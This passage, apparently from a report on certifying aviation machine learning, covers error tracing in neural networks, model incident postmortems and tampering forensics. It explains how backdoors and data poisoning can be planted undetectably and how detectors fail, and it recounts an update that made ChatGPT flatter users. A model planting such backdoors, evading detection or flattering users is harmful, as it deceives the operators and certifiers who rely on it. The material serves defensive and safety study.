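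The wrong labels are less clear-cut, because investigators would have found a mistake worth correcting but would not yet have linked those 400 pictures to this runway. If the records show no mistake, they document how the developers made the model but don't explain the failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues call such records "traceability", using the term only in the looser sense of record-keeping.

That leaves explainability, which EASA divides by audience. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed insight into the model, partly to find and explain errors. Pilots and controllers need explanations they can understand in the time they have. EASA wants systems to indicate how confident they are in an output and to monitor whether conditions are still inside the approved domain. A message that the picture is too dark could stop a crew from relying on the detector. It also gives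 an investigator a condition of use to examine, but it was designed to help people decide what to do next.

Explainability for developers is the only item on EASA's list that addresses the inside of the network, and it is also the item on which EASA offers the least help. EASA requires applicants to identify and document suitable methods, and mentions a few for image networks, such as maps of the parts of a picture that influenced the output. It calls this material illustrative because the methods apply mainly to computer vision, and it expects them to evolve with research. The other records on the list help narrow the search for an error's cause and catch ordinary mistakes.

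### Draft rules and a draft standard

None of this is binding law yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a draft rule open for comment (formally a "notice of proposed amendment"). According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. The agency told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars certified systems from continuing to learn in operation. Developers may retrain a system offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

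The proposal is a general framework and does not yet connect to the rules for specific areas such as aircraft and air traffic control. A second notice is supposed to do that, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned it for 2026. In September, EASA (2026) described its recent work to Asian and Pacific regulators and listed only the first notice. It also listed a new draft of the concept paper, published in June, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). In the meantime, EASA can handle applications one at a time, through conditions written for a single project.

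A rule of this kind sets what developers must achieve, and they normally look to an industry standard such as DO-178C for an accepted way to achieve it. For machine learning, that standard is meant to be ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. The joint committee has been working towards it since the *Statement of Concerns*. The first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report that June still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

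The first edition will be narrow. The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. For airborne systems, it goes no higher than level C, which is also EASA's limit. Air traffic control has its own scale of software levels, from 1 (strictest) to 4, and the draft goes up to level 2, although EASA's 2024 paper excluded levels 1 and 2. An applicant with a level 2 air traffic control system could therefore meet the standard and still not have the system accepted by EASA, unless the draft's limit or EASA's changes.

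The draft also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports. Postponing security is awkward because unreadable weights can hide deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. Postponing human factors is awkward because developers often justify a low assurance level by saying that a pilot will catch the system's mistakes, and that depends on how pilots behave.

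Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the FAA, which is concerned that the standard emphasises the development process rather than the deployed product. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, and then show that the installed system meets them. These properties include how closely outputs match the expected ones, how large the errors are statistically, how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Applicants would then trace each requirement to measured behaviour and would not need to trace it to individual weights.

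The FAA can object to process here even though DO-178C is mostly process, because a conventional process produces code that a reviewer can compare with the requirement. A training run, however carefully documented, produces a file of weights, and the reviewer can do little with it except run it. The committee would say that it has not neglected the product. Its slides describe the approach as performance-based and define safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds. In practice the two positions may be closer than the dispute suggests, because both end with measuring errors on test data. Such measurement is workable for modest targets but not for level A.

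### The cruise-level adviser

Europe is writing its general rules first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. The best-documented project is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Collins sent the FAA a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The two sides then agreed on a method for showing compliance at level D. The FAA recorded the method in an "issue paper", the document it uses to settle new questions for a particular project.

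The agreement concerns the method and does not by itself mean that the function is flying. Collins engineer Kyle Ford said at a panel discussion that the aim was to test the certification path itself (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*), so the company was not seeking a new capability. Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

The low level mattered for two reasons. First, little happens if the network is wrong, since a poor suggestion only wastes some fuel and the pilot can ignore it. Second, as Cofer describes DO-178C, testers at level D treat all software as a black box. They show that it meets its requirements, but pay very little attention to the implementation and none to unintended functions. Level D therefore never required most of the links that a network breaks. Ford told the panel that he saw no need to reinvent assurance. He was right for this function, but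 the same argument would not hold at level C, where developers have to trace the code and cover it with tests.

It also mattered that engineers could check the cruise-level adviser's answers against the conventional algorithm, which can supply the answer for any input. With a runway detector, a person has to look at each picture and decide what the right answer is. Suppose a function like the adviser's takes four numbers, and testers try 100 values of each, which makes 100 million combinations. If the algorithm needs a hundredth of a second for each, fifty processors can check the network's answers across the whole grid in under six hours. No such grid is possible for images. Even for a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible versions has more than 24,000 digits.

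With a check like this, testers who find that the network is wrong in one part of the grid do not need to know which weights caused the error. They can forbid using the network there or fall back on the algorithm, and they can repeat the whole comparison with little effort after retraining.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify novel machine-learning algorithms, provided the applicant supplies good data and analysis. The project does not fully support this conclusion, because the adviser was both simple and low in criticality, and its acceptance does not show whether either property alone would have been enough. Cofer, one of the three authors, had argued in 2023 that either could be. He thought a complex network might pass at level D on its tests and some extra documentation. He also thought a simple network, with a few numerical inputs of known range, might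 reach even level A if its developers could rule out unintended behaviour by mathematical proof or extremely dense testing. He did not think complex networks could yet meet the objectives for the higher levels, and he named vision as the continuing difficulty.

Some engineers most want to certify vision systems at level A. In the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), GE researchers work towards a safety case for a system that helps line an aircraft up with the runway. They use "Overarching Properties", an alternative to following DO-178C objective by objective. Developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last property looks especially hard to show for a neural network, because developers must first identify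 which parts of the network are extra.

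## How far can engineers trace a neural network's error to its cause?

Suppose the runway detector misses a runway in a clear daylight picture. Investigators check the records that EASA asks for and find no cracked lens, wrong label or outdated copy of the model, so they have to examine the network itself. Researchers have built methods to look for the cause in the picture, the training examples or the network's internal values. Most successes involve errors whose cause the researchers already knew, often because they had planted it. Companies that have traced errors in models already in use have mostly done so by comparing logs and versions.

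### Heatmaps of the input

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of a picture by how much they mattered to the output. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the score for "runway" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the picture and S is the score. Another kind, integrated gradients, adds up these gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Grad-CAM works from one of the network's last layers and gives a coarser map.

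Heatmaps help investigators find which conditions of use contribute to an error. If a heatmap highlights a patch of wet tarmac, for example, they can test the network on wet surfaces. They first need to check that the map reflects what the network computes, because a map that only outlined the objects in the picture would also look convincing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the heatmap changed. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should have looked quite different from those of a network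 trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines shapes. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The sign of the scores (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) changed almost at once, but people could still see the bird in the map after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging a map by eye can mislead.

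Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the weights. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment closer to an error investigation. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, and pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. The networks learned the shortcut, and pasting the tag onto an older child's X-ray switched the answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

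When an X-ray carried the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it, even for normal networks that ignored the tag. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The faulty networks' maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, and the normal networks' maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

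The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only a faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. Even among people whom the researchers had warned about shortcuts, only the group using TCAV gave a median as low as 2. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it can find the hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

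*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and notes that the field has no agreed way of comparing them. Whatever the method of comparison, an explanation that covers only the test image can miss a cause in the training images. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the shortcut was a patch in the training images. Researchers ran Grad-CAM on a misclassified test image, but it showed no patch because that image had none. They found the patch only by using a method that examines the training images.

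Feature attribution also has a mathematical limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the model's output minus its output at a baseline. It proves that two models can receive the same score for a feature and still respond to that feature in opposite ways. If brightness is the only input, for example, its score is the output at the real brightness minus the output at the baseline. That difference could be 0.3 whether the output would rise or fall if the picture were slightly brighter. An investigator who wants to know whether a slightly brighter picture would have helped learns nothing from the score alone, and would do better to brighten the picture and run the network again.

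### Which training examples mattered?

Engineers use training-data attribution to try to determine how an output would have changed if some examples had been missing from training. They could remove an example and retrain, but testing each of a million examples this way would mean retraining a million times.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It estimates the effect of removing a training example z on the loss for a test case t:

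change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the example pulls on the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights move, so H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the other examples resist that pull. ∇L(t) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the test case. A negative result means removing the example would have reduced the error.

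For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns to predict the average of 100 readings. The average is 10, and one faulty reading is 60. With the usual squared loss, the curvature is 1 and the faulty reading's gradient is 10 − 60 = −50. The formula therefore predicts that removing the reading would change the parameter by −50/100 = −0.5. The true change is −0.505.

The formula is harder to apply to neural networks for two reasons. First, H has p² entries for a model with p parameters, so a network with two billion parameters would need four billion billion entries. Koh and Liang found a way to estimate the result without writing H out. Second, the formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is usually not true of neural networks. In tests on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining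 for a simple statistical model, but estimates for large networks have been much less accurate.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested how well existing methods predict a model's losses after some of its training examples are removed. They removed random batches of 1% of the examples, retrained the model, and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. On a small image network, the best existing methods reached a correlation of only 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, they did no better than guessing.

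MAGIC, the paper's own method, reached 0.96 and 0.97. It works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how each example's weight affected the final output, rather than approximating H. Its predictions get worse as more data is removed, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the original training set. It also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so many standard procedures have to be adjusted first.

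Tracing one output this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. An investigator might accept that for one crash, but probably not for every error in a test campaign. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by measuring combinations of outputs in one pass and estimating the individual ones. They tested this on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The Gemma result also covers only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training, so it cannot connect an error to the much larger body of text the model learned from earlier.

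Investigators who had an accurate list of influential examples would still need to recognise a cause in it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether this is possible with three approximations of the influence formula that need less computation. They searched the training text for sentences with a particular property, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", removed all they found, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly, because it had probably learned those answers from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether those sentences were among the ten that each method ranked as most influential.

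The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right property. For "himself" and "herself", at most 30% did in the largest model, whereas an ordinary keyword search found such sentences every time. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% did. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the sentences that one method ranked highest for a fact contained only one of the fact's two names.

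The methods may not be entirely at fault, since thousands of sentences that mention Paris without France could have contributed to the answer. The Wikipedia model got right about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. After the researchers removed the supporting sentences and retrained, the new model got 261 of these wrong, but it got right roughly 160 facts that the old model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can lead the model to correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. If a model still gets a fact right after every sentence stating it has been removed, no single training example is the cause, and the same could be true of an error.

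These were small models, but results for larger ones are similar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers change the data. Investigators can still use influence rankings to decide which examples to inspect, but they have to retrain the model to confirm what they find.

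A certifier has another reason to ask for that confirmation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. A manufacturer that would rather blame a supplier's data than its own could try several methods and report only one that points to the supplier. An authority could prevent this by specifying the method before anyone sees the results.

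### Changing values inside the network

Activation patching, unlike heatmaps and influence scores, directly changes the activations inside the network. To use it on the runway detector, engineers would need two similar pictures, one that the network got right and one that it got wrong.

1. They run the network on the good picture and save the value of every unit.
2. They run it on the bad picture, but overwrite one unit's value with the saved one.
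3. They check whether the answer changes to "runway".
4. They repeat this for other units, or for groups of units.

If overwriting one unit's value corrects the network's answer, that value carried information that led the network to answer differently on the two pictures. This evidence is stronger than a correlation because it comes from an intervention. It doesn't explain why the unit had a different value on the picture the network got wrong, or show that the unit is faulty.

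A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the units' values as a larger set of "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many correspond to something recognisable. In circuit tracing, researchers then map which features strengthened or weakened which others as the network produced a particular output.

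The best-known example of tracing an error comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. The trace suggested that features for declining to answer are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model did not have the right answer. The researchers tested this mechanism on an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude normally declined to say which sport he played, but when they activated the features for known answers, it replied that he played chess.

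This is much closer to the Ariane 5 report than a heatmap is. It identifies an internal state that led to the failure, and it predicts that the model will make similar mistakes about other people whose names it recognises but about whom it has little information. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the traces captured only part of the computation. This limited coverage matters because a certifier must also account for the errors that can't be traced.

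Internal analysis can also help repair a network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a test on seven image categories that earlier research had linked to shortcuts. One network, for instance, treated graffiti as a sign of a freight car. The researchers traced the circuit for one image in each category, identified the shortcut feature and disabled it. The network then relied less on the shortcut and lost little overall accuracy. The results came close to those of SpuFix, an existing method for removing shortcuts.

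A repair like this is more local than retraining, because the engineers can say what they switched off and check which inputs it affected. They would still have to rerun the old tests, since a feature that responds to graffiti might be useful elsewhere. The researchers also knew before they started which categories had shortcuts. In the runway case, somebody would have to recognise the suspicious feature in the circuit without that knowledge.

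Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is an incomplete explanation of the answer because the models can also reason without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that this ability increases as pretraining, the long first stage of training, improves.

### When the cause is a random number

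Suppose the runway markings are visible in every training picture that shows runway lights. One network might learn to recognize a runway by its lights and another by its markings. They would get the same score on test pictures of the same kind, but if an airport switched its lights off, only the first would miss the runway.

The training data and the test score together don't determine which of many possible networks the developers get, a problem D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained the same kind of network several times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance choices. Networks for detecting eye disease scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed noticeably on images from a type of camera missing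 from the training data.

If one random seed produces a network that detects the runway and another produces one that misses it, the seed is a cause of the failure in the ordinary sense. But changing the seed is not a useful correction, because it was arbitrary and a new one may fix this picture and break another. It is more useful to know that the training data allowed both outcomes, because developers can then add pictures with the lights off. They have to discover that gap first, perhaps by training several networks and looking for pictures on which their outputs differ.

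Underspecification also limits training-data attribution. Ilyas and Engstrom write f for the output after retraining and f̂ for a method's prediction of it. If E stands for the average over random seeds, then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The second is the variation between seeds, which they describe as "unattributable" to data. MAGIC avoids this variation by fixing the seed and the order of the examples, so it estimates how this particular network would have behaved if trained on different data. To use it, developers must be able to replay the original training run exactly. An authority that wants investigators to have this option should require the necessary records before training starts, because nobody can reconstruct them after an accident.

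Rankings of input features have a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, in a computer-checked proof, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the runway example, a faithful ranking would put the lights first for one network and the markings first for the other. A stable ranking would have to give the same order for both networks, since they perform equally well. The only way to meet both requirements is to leave the lights and markings unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. After retraining a network, a manufacturer might therefore present a different "main cause" for the same output, even if the ranking method worked properly both times.

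### Logs, versions and rollback

Engineers made little use of any of these methods in the best-documented inquiries into deployed models. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

- A routing error sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to the way servers shared the load.
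- A faulty configuration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so that Thai characters could appear in an English answer.
- A change to the code that picks each next word exposed an older bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

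The third bug resembles Ariane 5's. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. The bug's symptoms changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, which fits the "elusive" faults that Avižienis and colleagues describe. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the bug.

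They could do so without interpreting the network's weights because the faults were in the conventional software around it. Some failures in aircraft and weapons will also have such causes, and an investigator should rule these out first. Finding the three bugs still took weeks, partly because they overlapped and partly because Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline. For one model, the engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug but rolled back the change anyway.

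In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model behind ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. This behaviour came from training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

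OpenAI later published an "early assessment" of the cause. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Engineers could test this by retraining the model with each change left out in turn, but OpenAI's account describes no such experiment, so the decision to combine the changes remains a plausible but undemonstrated cause.

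The rollback worked without that link. Unlike retraining, it also restored a network whose test record still applied. Certifiers therefore have a good reason to require developers to keep the previous approved version ready to install. Rollback doesn't help when the first version fails, or when the old version has the same fault and nobody has noticed.

Comparing versions can also narrow the search to a single instruction. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another set of complaints, about its programming tool, to three product changes. One was a line in the standing instructions that told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers then removed lines from the instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this line caused a 3% drop on one of them. They cannot say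 how its 25 or so words about length made the model worse at programming.

The most complete trace of an error through training concerns OpenAI's models, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that uses of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creatures, and found that the reward for nerdiness favoured outputs that mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

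That explained the goblins in nerdy answers but not those in other answers. The investigators tracked both during training and saw them increase by nearly the same proportion. They concluded that the habit had spread from the nerdy answers to the others, probably in part because developers reused the model's outputs as training examples. They removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and developed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

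This inquiry connected a development decision to training data and then to behaviour, which the investigators of the imaginary rocket could not do. It had some advantages that an inquiry into a missed runway would lack. Anyone can search for the word "goblin", the models had produced it often enough to count, and the company had recorded which reward scored which output. If a detector missed one runway in 50,000 landings, investigators would have only one picture to study, and they would first have to find out what it has in common with pictures the detector has not yet processed.

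## Can an investigator tell a defect from tampering?

Suppose the runway detector starts to miss runways at dusk, and investigators trace the problem to 400 evening training pictures that show a lit runway but are labelled "no runway". A careless contractor could have mislabelled them, and so could a saboteur. If the pictures, the labels and the random seed are the same, training produces the same weights in both cases. The investigators therefore cannot tell from the network alone whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or tampering.

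Deliberate interference with a system's data, parameters, software or inputs is called a compromise. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, uses the broader term "AI corruption", which covers both deliberate and unintentional manipulation. That suits testers, who want to find a failure whatever its origin. The people who respond to it need to know more:

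- If a contractor was careless, the developers can correct the labels, retrain the network and test the new version.
- If a supplier was hostile, correcting 400 labels may leave other damage in place. The operator has reason to withdraw the model and to re-examine everything else that came from that supplier.
- If an intruder changed the labels on the developers' own servers, the developers have to find out how the intruder got in before they retrain, because otherwise the next version is exposed too. They also have to save logs that they would normally overwrite.

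Whether an error comes from a defect or from tampering also affects what the test results mean. A certifier who accepts one missed runway in 50,000 landings assumes that the misses occur more or less at random. An attacker who can cause a miss at will can choose which landing it affects, and might make the backup system miss at the same moment.

### What each kind of tampering leaves behind

Data poisoning compromises a system by altering its training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger known to the attacker. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's parameters directly. Each kind of tampering leaves traces in a different place, and each can look much like an accidental defect.

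| Tampering | Where investigators might find a trace | Innocent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Training examples with odd labels or an odd origin | A labelling mistake |
| Backdoor | Normal test scores, but a consistent failure when one feature is present | A shortcut the network learned by itself |
| Altered parameters | An installed file that differs from the approved one | An outdated version or a bad conversion |
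| Deceptive input | Only in the recorded input or at the scene | Dirt, glare or unusual weather |

Checking labels does not catch all poisoning. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks, which change both the data and the labels, from "clean-label" attacks, which change only the data and leave every label correct. A deceptive input changes neither the training data nor the weights, so investigators may have nothing to examine if they did not record it.

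Backdoors are the hardest kind of tampering to distinguish from innocent behaviour. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to find them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural trojans", shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it just like a planted trigger. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* makes a similar point about language models. If someone writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish, which is mechanically a sort of backdoor. It is not malicious, but a detector that looks for conditional behaviour cannot distinguish it from a backdoor that is.

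Testers cannot try every possible trigger, a task the National Academies call "intractable". Even a patch of 5 by 5 grey pixels has more than 10^60 possible versions, not counting the different places it could appear in the picture. Their report also recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the system in use for a drop in performance. Monitoring helps against an attack that degrades the system generally, but less against one that causes a single failure at a chosen moment.

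The National Academies found that published attacks on AI mostly require unimpeded access to the model, and judged them unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. They thought ordinary attacks on software and networks might be the larger risk. This argument is reasonable for outsiders, but it does not cover a company that trains the model for the customer, since that company has unimpeded access from the start.

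### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company hired to train a model could, in some cases, hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

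Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ one from the dishonest firm. An inspection program D examines a model and outputs 1 if it decides that there is a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a feasible time,

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible.

"Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. A detector that falsely flags 5% of honest models would also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so it would do no better than picking models at random.

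The paper proves two main versions, which differ in what the inspector may see. In the black-box version, the inspector can only try inputs. The firm can start from any model, and the altered model behaves differently from the original only when the input carries a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key. An inspector who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, so the proof assumes that signatures are secure. The guarantee does not cover an inspector who opens the model's file.

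In the white-box version, the inspector sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The firm runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with those random numbers. This proof covers "random Fourier features", a method in which the model's first stage is random and training adjusts only what follows. It assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) are hard, and cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a comparable result for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

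The theorem shows that no inspection method available to a certifier can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It does not show that the white-box technique works on a modern deep network trained in the usual way, a question Goldwasser and colleagues left open. It also does not show that real attackers build their backdoors this way, and a clumsy backdoor can still be detected.

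*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further for attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

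However, the defender needs as many examples as the attacker used, and investigators of a single missed runway have only one. The proof also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. Still, the two results together suggest that a certifier should be most careful about whoever runs the training, who might be able to plant a trigger rule with cryptographic protection. A data supplier who can only mislabel pictures cannot do this.

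### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors, and compares it to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The paper's example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by n. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs.

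Suppose n is 100 and a user wants 30 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 30 + 17 = 47 and 45 − 17 = 28, then for 47 + 28 = 75. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which soon becomes almost certain to be correct. An attacker who had sabotaged "30 + 45" would gain nothing, because the user never asks the program that question.

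The method works only if the correct answer for one input can be worked out from the correct answers for several random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works for tasks where the truth is close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. They call their evidence for real-world models preliminary. Nobody knows how to replace one runway picture with several random pictures whose correct labels reveal the label of the first.

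A simpler defence is to add random noise to the input to try to disrupt the trigger. The 2022 paper found that the defender must know roughly how large the attacker's change is for this to work. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt every input near the target, so that noise makes no difference.

Other researchers have methods without such proofs. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues add known backdoors to a suspect language model. They observed that the unknown backdoor's internal representation then clusters with those of the known ones, and they retrain the model to give harmless answers to the whole cluster. They do not need to know the original trigger. But Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved after several years of work, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

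Cleaning a suspect model protects users but does not show investigators whether there was anything to remove. The operator should therefore keep an untouched copy, or investigators will lose evidence they need to decide whether to look for an intruder.

### How well do detectors work?

TrojAI is the largest test of backdoor detection so far. It began in 2020, and teams from universities and companies submitted detectors that the organisers ran on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The organisers scored each detector on how well it ranked backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones. A score of 1 means that it ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, and guessing would score 0.5.

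The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to search for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably the more successful of the two, particularly on larger models.

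Some detectors that scored perfectly in the competition did much worse outside it. In one round on language models, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams scored 1. The organisers then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions, a similar change lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. So weaker backdoors do not always escape detection, but an attacker who accepts a trigger that sometimes fails may have a better chance of hiding it. Reese and colleagues also found detectors extremely sensitive to details of training such as the learning rate, or step size.

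A tool that detects tampering can raise false alarms on clean models trained differently from those it was tested on. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that flagged every backdoored model in its tests, but the researchers had measured false alarms only on models trained in one way. When they trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two crossed the threshold. A correction removed both false alarms and kept the detections. The paper also acknowledges that its threshold for one family of models rests on a single clean example. Before using such a tool, an authority would have to ask how the suspect model was trained and check the false-alarm rate on clean models trained the same way.

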